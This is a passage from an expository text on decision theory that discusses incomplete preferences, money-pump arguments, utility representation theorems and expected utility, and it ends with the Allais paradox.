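5. If Leo were indifferent between law and the clarinet, then by 2 and 4 he would prefer law-plus to the clarinet, which contradicts 3.
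6. So he is not indifferent. Since he has no strict preference either, he has a gap, and his preferences are incomplete.

The first three premises describe Leo. The fourth follows from the transitivity of weak preference, and the argument uses it once, to infer that if Leo's two original options tied, he would prefer the one improved by $1,000 to the other. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, shows that even versions of the argument that seem to avoid this premise rely on it. Messerli and Reuter, for instance, substitute one of the tied options for the other as though "equally preferred" meant "identical". Two options can tie without being interchangeable in every other comparison, so the substitution already assumes the premise.

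### Is it really a gap?

Perhaps Leo has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is, in which case premise 1 or premise 3 is false. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person in this position could conclude only that he was uncertain how the options compared. That is plausible for careers, which last for decades and turn out in ways nobody foresees. It is less plausible for someone who has just drunk coffee and tea, cares only about which tasted better, and finds that a slightly better coffee still doesn't beat the tea. Ignorance also explains uncertainty about which career is better more easily than it explains a missing preference. If Leo has compared the careers carefully and still has no ranking, it is hard to see what hidden preference he could be ignorant of.

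John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. "Prefers", or "better than" in Broome's own discussion, may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. It would then be neither true nor false that Leo prefers law to the clarinet, although every way of making the word precise would give him a complete ranking. The first premise would not be strictly true. Vagueness would also explain why, if the legal salary kept rising, Leo would eventually clearly prefer law, but nobody expects to find the exact $1,000 that created the preference. A defender of gaps can reply that some pairs of options are clearly unranked and others are borderline, though Broome rejects that combination. The choice between these readings also affects other arguments. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the money pump for transitivity works if rational preferences may be indeterminate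 but must be complete, and fails if they may be incomplete.

Ruth Chang accepts that none of the three standard relations holds between the careers, but she thinks they are comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. To support this, she imagines a clarinettist so bad that his career is plainly worse than the legal one, then improves that career in tiny steps until it is as good as the one open to Leo. If no tiny step can turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, the careers must still be comparable at the end. But the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes. In the formalism, parity looks the same as incomparability, because in both cases neither weak preference holds. The difference is that if the careers are on a par, Leo can say that he compared them and found either a reasonable choice, whereas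 if they are incomparable, the comparison gave him no answer.

One can also keep completeness and give up the transitivity rule in premise 4. Raleigh argues that, given premises 1 to 3 and completeness, Leo must be indifferent between law and the clarinet, so the rule fails. Raleigh concludes that the case alone gives no reason to abandon completeness instead of transitivity, and that people who find the standard argument persuasive have already decided to trust transitivity more. Ordinary people may not share that trust. Raleigh reports that when Messerli and Reuter put hard cases like this one to subjects, the answers suggested that a significant majority would violate transitivity.

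Part of this disagreement is about the word "indifferent". If it means ranking two options exactly equal, Leo is not indifferent, and his preferences are incomplete. If it means only that he prefers neither, completeness is true by definition, and he violates transitivity instead. His strict preferences are the same under both descriptions. Standard theory rules them out either way, because it requires the extra $1,000 to make him prefer the option that includes it.

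### Do gaps prevent rational choice?

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) show in *Small amendment arguments* that the argument can work with any of three slight changes, one of which is an improvement. For each change, they start from a person who prefers neither law nor the clarinet to the other and work out exactly which rule the argument needs.

| Change to the legal career | What the person reports | Rule the argument needs |
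|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Prefers the new version to the old, but not to the clarinet | If A ≻ B and B ~ C, then A ≻ C |
| Slightly worse | Prefers the old version to the new, but does not prefer the clarinet to the new | If A ~ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C |
| Different but equally good | Is indifferent between the versions, but has a strict preference between the new one and the clarinet | If A ~ B and B ~ C, then A ~ C |

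Their example of an equally good change is a music lover who compares a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* with Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009 and prefers neither. She is indifferent between Dylan's first and second concerts, but she prefers the second to the opera because of a song he played only that night. She is less plausible than Leo, since the song doesn't also make her prefer the second concert to the first.

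All three rules follow from transitivity. A weaker condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, requires that if a chain of weak preferences leads from A to B, the agent does not strictly prefer B to A. This condition is enough to show that there is a gap somewhere, but not where it is. Leo might be indifferent between law and the clarinet, and be unable to compare the clarinet with law-plus. A set of preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if it satisfies Suzumura's condition.

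Gaps seem to threaten rational choice because a menu may then contain no optimal option, meaning one the agent weakly prefers to every other. Van Hees and colleagues reply that premises 1 to 3 don't establish that an optimal option can be missing. Leo could be indifferent between the clarinet and both versions of the legal career. His preferences would then be complete and free of strict circles, and both law-plus and the clarinet would be optimal on a menu of all three.

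But those preferences violate Suzumura's condition. Leo weakly prefers law to the clarinet and the clarinet to law-plus, yet strictly prefers law-plus to law. He could start with law-plus, swap it for the clarinet and then the clarinet for law, never trading for anything he ranked lower, and end up $1,000 worse off. If his preferences have gaps instead, there need not be such a chain of weak preferences. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the small-improvement argument may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete.

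This is reassuring as long as people trade only for things they weakly prefer. Someone with a gap in their preferences might also accept a swap because they do not prefer what they already have, and the money pump for completeness depends on such swaps.

### A money pump across a gap

The simplest version, which goes back to Chang, has two steps. Leo holds the legal post and can exchange it for the clarinet. He prefers neither, so he may agree. He can then exchange the clarinet for the legal post at $1,000 less than he was first offered. He still prefers neither, so he may agree again. He then has a worse version of what he started with.

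Nothing forces him to do this. If he refuses the second swap, the exploiter has only traded one career for another. To get a pump that works every time, Gustafsson needs further premises, of which four matter most:

- If a gap survives a slight worsening of one option, it also survives some slight worsening of the other.
- Anything the agent has already given up is a sunk cost, as in the argument against circular preferences.
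- If a series of choices is irrational although the preferences behind it are not, at least one choice in the series is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent in fact does later.

Ending up with the worse legal post is irrational, because Leo could have kept the better one. So one of his two swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second, since by then the better post is no longer available and he prefers neither remaining option to the other. It must therefore be the first, and because later events don't affect its rationality, that swap is irrational even if Leo would go on to keep the clarinet. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent with gaps must be cautious, which means not giving up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something not preferred to that worse version.

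This caution protects Leo from the two-step pump. Gustafsson then designs a longer one that uses it against him.

| Offer | If Leo accepts | If Leo refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a small fee to end the trading | He keeps law, less the fee | He gets offer 2 |
| 2. Pay double the fee to end the trading | He keeps law, less double the fee | He gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap law for the clarinet | He ends with the clarinet | He gets offer 4 |
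| 4. Swap law for the clarinet and pay a fee | He ends with the clarinet, less the fee | He keeps law |

At offer 4 Leo might accept or refuse. If he refuses offer 3, he could therefore end up with the clarinet less a fee when he could have had it for nothing, so, being cautious, he would accept offer 3. Refusing offer 2 thus means ending with the clarinet. He has no preference between the clarinet and law less double the fee, so he might accept or refuse offer 2 as well. If he refuses offer 1, he could then lose double the fee, so he cautiously pays the single fee at once, although he could have kept the same post for nothing by refusing all four offers.

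Leo's caution is strange, because the only danger he pays to avoid is his own later choice, and none of his preferences inclines him to choose badly. He might even know that he always keeps what he has when he prefers neither option. Gustafsson answers that none of the argument's premises is about what the agent expects to do, so this knowledge shouldn't matter unless it would be irrational for Leo to break his habit, and the premise about sunk costs implies that it wouldn't be.

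Wlodek Rabinowicz has attacked the premise about series of choices. An agent might be undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts the clarinet above both legal posts and one that puts it below both. Each swap in the two-step pump makes sense on one of the rankings, but making both swaps makes sense on neither, because both rankings put the better legal post above the worse one. The series would then be irrational although no single step is. Gustafsson replies that this kind of irrationality could never guide anyone, because it would not require the agent to do anything differently at any moment.

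### Refusing anything worse than what one has turned down

Leo can escape both pumps by following the rule of never taking an option he ranks below one he has already turned down. In the two-step pump, he may swap law for the clarinet, but he must then refuse the worse legal post. In the longer pump, the rule excludes offer 2 once he has refused offer 1. He may take the clarinet at offer 3, but if he refuses it, he can't take the clarinet less a fee at offer 4. Either way, he ends with law or the clarinet and pays nothing.

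The rule also never makes him act against a preference, provided that his strict preferences are transitive and he knows what offers are coming. Suppose that at his last choice the rule forbade the option he preferred because that option was worse than something he had declined. The other option would be even worse, so everything ahead of him would have been worse than the thing he declined, and with foresight he would have taken it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) developed a formal rule for choices over time that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps. It argues that this work and Thornley's from the same year strongly challenge Gustafsson's premise about sunk costs.

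Leo's rule does violate that premise, since it makes his choice depend on options he no longer has. Resolute choice violated it too, but it required Mr. S. to turn down a job he preferred in order to keep his plan. Leo's rule never requires him to turn down an option he prefers, because it only settles choices between options when he prefers neither to the other. The money pump for completeness is therefore much weaker than the one against circular preferences. This also weakens Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity, which has completeness as a premise.

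Leo's rule may not protect him from a loss when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice he faces. If it lands heads, he can have law without a fee or the clarinet with one. If it lands tails, he can have the clarinet without a fee or law with one. He could pay the fee in both cases without breaking his rule, because he would never take anything worse than what he had just refused. But that plan gives him an even chance of each career with a fee, and the opposite plan gives him the same chances without one. To be sure of avoiding the loss, he has to settle both choices before the toss. The more such events there are, the more choices he must settle in advance, and the more he will act like someone with a complete ranking.

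### What people do when they don't have to choose

Experiments that make people pick one option from every menu cannot easily detect incomplete preferences, because people who cannot rank the options still have to pick one. Several researchers have given participants other ways to respond.

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices came close to maximising a utility function with at least one tie between different goods, and typically more than three. Some apparent inconsistency in ordinary experiments may therefore come from forcing people to break ties. The design is less informative about incomplete preferences, because someone who selects two items may consider them equal or be unable to rank them, and one would not expect many hard comparisons among consumer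 goods.

Letting people postpone a choice at a cost is a more direct test. An indifferent person gains nothing by waiting, so they should pick at random and save the money. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), a survey of the subject, describes how Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) counted two options as incomparable whenever someone would pay a little to delay choosing. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) uses a similar method with 75 menus of lotteries. Subjects could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random and played out the lottery the subject had chosen from it. Anyone who had deferred on that menu had to choose then, and lost 0.5 euros or pounds from the prize.

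Paying to wait is decent evidence that a person isn't indifferent. It is weaker evidence of a lasting gap in their preferences, because people may also defer when they have a ranking but need more time to work it out, or when they dislike deciding. And someone with a real gap may pick at once to avoid the fee, so a low rate of deferral wouldn't show that preferences are complete. An experiment mentioned in the 2018 survey let people say outright that two options were incomparable. This avoids the fee but relies on their using the word as the experimenter does.

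Offering a coin flip could serve the same purpose as offering deferral, but only if the experimenter also makes small improvements to one option. Someone who is indifferent and someone who cannot rank the options might both be happy to let a coin decide. If the experimenter then adds a little money to one option, the indifferent person should stop using the coin, while the person who cannot rank the options may continue to use it.

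Researchers can also look for gaps in a person's preferences by asking whether some incomplete preference could explain all of their ordinary choices. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro, with Daniel Cajueiro, 2025) shows that this becomes computationally hard when researchers can't decide which menus they observe. Part of the difficulty is that incomplete preferences are compatible with so many choices. A person with no preferences at all could choose anything from any menu without passing over an option they preferred.

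Real people may not fit either side of the philosophers' dispute about Leo. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental paper on choice under uncertainty, finds violations of completeness and transitivity together in its data. Economists have models that drop either one of these axioms and keep the other. A theory that drops both is coherent, but nobody has yet put it in the form shared by the standard models of risk and uncertainty, or tested it on data.

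## Representing a preference order by numbers

Economists rarely work with rankings directly. They prefer to work with numbers, and completeness and transitivity are what usually allows this. A function u, which assigns a number to each option, represents an agent's preferences if, for every pair of options,

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).

Economists call a function that assigns a number to each option a utility function if the agent strictly prefers whichever option has the higher number and is indifferent between options with equal numbers. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a numerical function of a certain form.

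Only complete and transitive preferences can have a utility function in this sense. Of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, and "at least as great as" is transitive, so preferences that match the order of the numbers must also be complete and transitive.

### Counting the options below

If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are also enough to guarantee that numbers can represent the preference order. To construct such a representation, let u(A) be the number of options that rank no higher than A, counting A itself. Ana's bicycle gets 3. The tram and the bus get 2 each, because they are tied and each counts the other as well as itself.

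1. Suppose A ≽ B. By transitivity, every option that ranks no higher than B also ranks no higher than A, so u(A) ≥ u(B).
2. Suppose A ≽ B is false. By completeness, B ≽ A, so B's count includes everything in A's count. It also includes B itself, which A's count does not. So u(B) > u(A).

If the options form an endless list, the counts may be infinite. One can instead give the first option a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and add up the weights. The total never exceeds 1, and both steps still work. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves this case by assigning numbers to the options one at a time. Each new option gets a number above, below or between those already assigned, and there is always room because a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) lies between any two numbers.

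### Why the differences mean nothing

Suppose Ana now prefers the tram to the bus, so she ranks all three options strictly. Each row of this table represents her preferences.

| | Bicycle | Tram | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| v | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| w | 0 | −1 | −50 |

As in Pareto's argument, every row has the same order but different gaps, so the sizes of the gaps mean nothing. Averages are arbitrary too, because the average of the numbers for bicycle and bus equals the tram's number in u, exceeds it in v and falls below it in w. We therefore can't infer from any row whether she would swap the tram for a coin toss between the other two.

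Any change to the numbers that preserves their order, including ties, gives another utility function for the same preferences. Such changes can produce every utility function for those preferences, because all of them rank the options in the same order. Making the differences between the numbers meaningful requires more information, such as preferences between lotteries.

### Infinite sets and continuity

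Consumer theory usually lets quantities vary continuously, so there are too many bundles of goods to put in a list. Complete and transitive preferences over such a set have a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of benchmark options such that whenever A ≻ B, some benchmark ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. For someone who prefers more money to less, the sums of money that are rational numbers can serve as benchmarks. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) calls this condition Debreu separability, after the economist Gérard Debreu.

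Benchmarks make it possible to adapt the counting method. Suppose they have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let u(A) be the total weight of the benchmarks that rank no higher than A, minus the total weight of those that rank no lower. If A ≻ B, some benchmark ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. If it ranks above B, its weight is added to u(A) but not to u(B). If it ties with B, its weight is subtracted from u(B) but not from u(A), so in either case A gets the higher number.

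It is hard to judge by reflection whether someone's preferences have such benchmarks, and Fishburn concedes that his version of the condition lacks a "simple, intuitive interpretation". Debreu's theorem of 1954 relies on a more natural condition, continuity. Suppose one series of options approaches A, another approaches B, and the agent weakly prefers each option in the first series to its counterpart in the second. Continuity requires that the agent then weakly prefer A to B. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) states Debreu's result that complete, transitive and continuous preferences have a continuous utility function if the space of options is connected and separable. Roughly, a connected space is in one piece, and a separable space has a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point. The space of bundles of goods in any non-negative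 quantities meets both conditions.

Dean's *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture proofs, shows why continuity supplies the benchmarks for bundles. Suppose A ≻ B and no bundle ranks strictly between them. The bundle halfway between A and B must then be at least as good as A or no better than B. In the first case let this midpoint replace A, in the second let it replace B, and repeat with the new pair. The two endpoints converge to a single bundle, which by continuity is both at least as good as the original A and no better than the original B. This implies B ≽ A, which contradicts the assumption. So some bundle ranks strictly between A and B, and by continuity so do all bundles close enough to it, including some with rational quantities. There are only countably many bundles with rational quantities, so they can serve as benchmarks.

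A continuous utility function has no jumps, so a tiny change to a bundle can't make a large difference to its utility. Continuity also guarantees that a consumer with a fixed budget and positive prices has a best affordable bundle. Discontinuous utility functions can represent the same preferences, because changing the numbers while preserving their order can introduce jumps.

### A ranking with no utility function

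A regulator might score each design for a machine on safety and cheapness, where each score can be any real number from 0 to 1. Suppose she always prefers the safer design, and considers cheapness only when two designs are equally safe. Her ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. It is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

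Suppose that some function u represented her preferences. For every safety score s, she prefers the design (s, 1) to the design (s, 0), so there is an interval of numbers between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). If t is a higher safety score than s, she prefers (t, 0) to (s, 1), so the interval for t lies entirely above the interval for s. Each interval contains a rational number, and no two intervals overlap, so there must be at least as many rational numbers as safety scores. But the rational numbers are countable, and the safety scores, which are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, are uncountable, so u cannot exist.

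Her ranking violates continuity. If the cheapest design has a safety score of exactly 0.5, she prefers an expensive design that scores even slightly higher, but she prefers the cheapest design if both score 0.5. She also has no marginal rate of substitution of the kind that Hicks and Allen used, because no cost saving makes up for any loss of safety.

In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticised finance texts, including one by Fama and Miller, for overlooking such cases and stating that completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist. He pointed out that one may not exist even when there is only one good. In Fishburn's example with a single quantity, someone ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, and prefers the positive number when two are equally far away. Each number and its negative then need their own interval of utility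 values, and again there are too many intervals to fit on the real line.

One solution is to let utility be a list of numbers. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that such lists, compared lexicographically, can represent an ordering of any set of options. The regulator's two scores form such a list. Other orderings need much longer lists, and Varma notes that even a countably infinite list is not always enough.

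These examples matter less in practice than in theory. If safety scores were whole numbers, s + c/2 would represent the regulator's ranking. Nobody can measure safety to infinitely many decimal places or choose among infinitely many designs, so no one could tell from her behavior that her ranking has no utility function.

### Differences too small to notice

The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar has no ordinary utility function either, since their indifference is not transitive. "Indifferent" here has its looser sense of preferring neither option. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, kept the numbers and added a threshold. In the simplest version, with a fixed threshold δ greater than zero,

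A ≻ B exactly when u(A) − u(B) > δ.

Let the utility of a cup be minus the number of grains in it, and let δ be 30. Cups with 0, 20 and 40 grains have utilities of 0, −20 and −40. The drinker is indifferent between the first and second cups, and between the second and third, because the utilities in each pair differ by only 20. But the drinker prefers the first cup to the third, because their utilities differ by 40, which is more than δ.

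Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. On a finite set, preferences have a fixed-threshold representation if and only if they satisfy two conditions for any options A, B, C and D:

- If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ D or D ≻ C.
- If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B.

A fixed threshold requires both conditions. In the first, u(A) exceeds u(C) by more than 2δ, so D cannot be within δ of both. In the second, the differences u(A) − u(B) and u(C) − u(D) add up to more than 2δ. Swapping B and D leaves the total unchanged, so at least one of the new differences must exceed δ. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes published a proof in 1958 that the conditions are also sufficient for finite sets. The problem for infinite sets remained open until 2011, when Induráin and Candeal solved it in *Semiorders and thresholds of utility discrimination*.

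The numbers now contain more information than an order. One can't change the 20-grain cup's number to −35, for example, because that would imply that the drinker notices the difference between it and the unsweetened cup. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that thresholds even allow comparisons of utility differences between people, an idea they trace to Edgeworth. These comparisons also assume that one person's just noticeable difference matters as much as another's, but a person with a fine palate doesn't obviously have more at stake in a cup of coffee.

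If the threshold varies from option to option, each option gets an interval of numbers instead of a single number, and A ≻ B exactly when A's whole interval lies above B's. Such preferences must satisfy the second condition but can violate the first. For example, someone might prefer a hotel they rate at 8 to one they rate at 6, and the hotel rated 6 to one they rate at 4, but have no preference between any of these and an unfamiliar hotel they would rate anywhere from 3 to 9.

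People may be unable to rank two options even when they notice the difference between them. Fishburn imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is about the right sum for a project and likes other sums less the further they are from it. This person prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between either sum and $1,080. Suppose they also prefer $1,080 to $1,085, and have no preference between $1,085 and either of the low sums. They can detect a difference of five dollars on either side of $1,000, but cannot compare a shortfall with an excess. These preferences violate the second condition, so neither a fixed threshold nor intervals can represent them.

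### One number for preferences with gaps

A utility function can't represent a preferential gap, because two numbers always stand in some order. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory for lotteries that requires less of the function. Its numbers must respect the preferences the agent has, but their order need not correspond to a preference:

- If A ≻ B, then u(A) > u(B).
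- If A ~ B, then u(A) = u(B).

Suppose a traveller scores hotels on location and comfort. She prefers one hotel to another only if it scores higher on one criterion and at least as high on the other. If each hotel scores higher on one criterion, she does not rank them.

| Hotel | Location | Comfort | Sum | Location + 3 × comfort | 3 × location + comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
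| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 7 |

She prefers A to B and can't rank C against either, just as Leo preferred law-plus to law and couldn't rank either against the clarinet. Each of the last three columns is a one-way representation of her preferences, since each gives A a higher number than B. But C ranks second by the sum, first in the next column and third in the last.

A one-way function is still useful for making choices. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) explains that the agent prefers no other available option to the one with the highest number, because any option she preferred would have a higher number. But the function doesn't distinguish a preference from a gap. Someone who saw only the sums would conclude that the traveller prefers A to C and C to B, and would predict that she never chooses C when A is available, although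 she might choose C.

On a finite or countable set, every transitive preference relation has a one-way representation, because one can extend the relation to a complete ranking and assign numbers to that ranking. On larger sets, transitivity does not guarantee a one-way representation. Fishburn shows that a countable set of benchmarks is sufficient but not always necessary, and *Existence of Richter-Peleg representation* (2025) gives a general characterisation of the relations that have such a representation, including some that are not transitive.

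### Functions that must all agree

A set of functions can represent an incomplete preference order, with A ≽ B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. For the traveller, the location and comfort scores are enough. A scores higher than B on both, but higher than C on only one and lower on the other, so A and C are unranked.

Representations of this kind are easy to find. For each option X, take the function that assigns 1 to every option that ranks at least as high as X, and 0 to all others. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity every function that assigns 1 to B also assigns 1 to A. If A ≽ B does not hold, the function for B assigns 1 to B and 0 to A. This works for any transitive preferences in which each option is at least as good as itself, so even the regulator's lexicographic ranking can be represented by a set of functions. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On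 the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the requirements remain surprisingly weak when the functions must be continuous or nearly continuous, but not when the set of functions must be finite.

However, maximising a single function from the set can lead to a less preferred choice. Suppose hotel D scores 3 for location and 2 for comfort. The traveller prefers A to D, but the two hotels have the same location score, so someone who maximised location alone might book D. Evren therefore looks for sets in which every function gives a higher value to one option than another whenever the agent strictly prefers it.

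Hotel D also illustrates a conflict between gaps and continuity. If A's location score fell from 3 to 2.99, the traveller would no longer prefer A to D, because D would be better on one criterion. An arbitrarily small change can thus turn a strict preference into a gap. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) cites a theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971 about transitive preferences on a connected space. If weak preferences hold in the limit, as Debreu's continuity requires, and strict preferences survive every small enough change, then the preferences are complete, unless there are no strict preferences. Anyone who believes in gaps therefore has to give up one of these two requirements. They are easy to confuse because the first implies the second when preferences are complete.

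Sometimes an analyst needs a complete ranking even though the agent's preferences are incomplete, and wants the one that distorts choices least. Nishimura and Ok (2024), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, measure the distortion by counting, across every possible menu, the options that are choosable under one relation but not the other. If the options are all the combinations of scores on two finite scales, the best complete ranking orders them by the sum of their scores. This is a reason to use the sum when one knows nothing else about the agent, but it depends on counting every menu equally. If a traveller mostly chooses between hotels like A and C, the sum will misdescribe her most of the time.

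Several sets of functions can together represent preferences that are neither complete nor transitive. *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (Nishimura and Ok, 2016) gives a representation in which A ≽ B exactly when every function in at least one of the sets assigns A at least as high a value as B. The preferences of the person who chose flats by comparing them on rent, light and quiet have this form. If each set represents two of the three criteria, the person prefers one flat to another exactly when it is better on both criteria in at least one set. Even circular preferences can therefore be represented numerically if each option can have more than one number.

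## Preferences between lotteries and expected utility

Ana's ranking of the bicycle, tram and bus does not determine whether she would give up the tram for a coin toss between the other two. If she also ranks such gambles consistently enough, the gaps between her utility numbers become meaningful. In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what this consistency requires.

Their theorem is about expected utility, the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A lottery with a 30% chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a 70% chance of one with utility 0 has an expected utility of 3. The theorem applies when the agent knows all the probabilities, so choices in which they are not given need a further theory.

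Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C can be prizes or further lotteries. In the form most authors now use, the axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness (A ≽ B or B ≽ A) and transitivity (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C), as before.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. In words, a small enough chance of a very bad or very good outcome does not reverse a strict preference.
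- Independence: for any probability p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. In words, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank.

For lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. As Gustafsson explains, extending this result to lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes requires a further axiom.

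### Measuring utility with a lottery

The proof also provides a procedure for measuring utility. Suppose Ravi satisfies the axioms, prefers more money to less, and is considering sums between 0 and 100 euros. Let u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1.

1. Ravi prefers a higher chance of 100 to a lower one. Compare a 70% chance of 100 with a 60% chance, where he otherwise gets nothing. Both lotteries contain a 60% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 0. They differ only in the remaining 10%, which yields 100 in one and 0 in the other, so by independence he prefers the first.
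2. Every sum has a matching lottery. As the chance of 100 rises from 0 to 1, Ravi switches at some point from preferring 40 for sure to preferring the lottery. By continuity he is indifferent at that point. If he still strictly preferred 40 there, he would also prefer it to slightly better odds, and the switch would come later. Say it comes at 60%. Then u(40) = 0.6.
3. Any lottery reduces to a chance of 100. Take a 50% chance of 40, a 20% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 0. By independence, Ravi does not mind if a 60% chance of 100 replaces the prize of 40. His total chance of 100 is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery.
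4. By step 1, he ranks the reduced lotteries by their chances of 100. By transitivity he ranks the original lotteries the same way, and so by expected utility.

Step 3 also assumes that Ravi cares only about the overall chance of each prize, not about whether he faces one draw or two. The notation hides this assumption, which real people do not always satisfy.

Ravi's choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. The table shows what happens under two other sets of numbers.

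| | u | 10 + 20u | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 euros | 0.6 | 22 | 0.36 |
| 100 euros | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Average for a coin toss between 100 and 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |

All three columns put the sums of money in the right order. Ravi prefers 40 for sure to the coin toss, and the averages of u and 10 + 20u agree with this, but the average of u² ranks the coin toss higher. The column 10 + 20u ranks every lottery correctly because the average of 10 + 20u is always 10 plus 20 times the average of u. The same is true of any a + bu with b above zero. No other function ranks every lottery correctly, because once the two end points have their numbers, step 2 fixes all the rest.

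Utility of this kind is on an interval scale, like temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Likewise, the increase in utility from 0 to 40 euros is one and a half times the increase from 40 to 100 in both columns (0.6 against 0.4 in the first, 12 against 8 in the second).

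### What the numbers mean

The theorem does not establish that Ravi wants the first 40 euros one and a half times as much as the next 60. Perhaps every euro matters equally to him, but he dislikes leaving things to chance. His friend Mei may not mind chance but have less use for each further euro. Both could be indifferent between 40 euros for sure and a 60% chance of 100, and both would then have u(40) = 0.6, so we cannot identify this difference between them from their preferences between lotteries.

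Although squaring the utility of each prize misranked the lotteries, squaring the expected utility of each lottery would keep them in order. The resulting numbers would represent Ravi's preferences just as faithfully, but they would not be averages of any utilities assigned to the prizes. The theorem therefore singles out u only among functions that rank lotteries by averaging, and we need a further argument to show that these functions, rather than the others, measure how much he wants things.

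The cautious reading is that u summarises how Ravi ranks lotteries. Treating u as a measure of how strongly he prefers things adds a premise about how strength of preference relates to risk, which may hold for some people and not others. Someone who accepts the premise can ask what else strength could be, since the risk a person will run to get something is a natural test of how badly they want it. But the trouble they will take to get it and their own comparison of two gains are also natural tests, and nothing guarantees that all these tests agree.

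On either reading, Ravi pursues money, or what he can buy with it, rather than utility. Forty euros gets a higher number than the coin toss because he prefers it, so the number cannot also be his reason for preferring it. Both a miser and a person who gives everything away can maximise expected utility. Since the zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, a utility of 0.6 for both Ravi and Mei does not show that 40 euros would do them equal good.

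### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million old francs, but later versions mostly use $1 million and $5 million. The gambles are easiest to compare as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
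| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. In the first problem they can have a million for certain and see no reason to risk it. In the second they will probably win nothing either way, and an 11% chance looks much like a 10% chance, so they choose the lottery with the larger prize.

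No utility function allows both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. If A ≻ B, then

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

If D ≻ C, then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so a person can't explain the choices by saying that the fifth million means little to them. In the table, tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Independence implies that the shared tickets make no difference, so anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. One can try to defend independence by counting the regret of drawing ticket 1 in B as part of the outcome, but that raises the separate question of how finely to describe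 outcomes.

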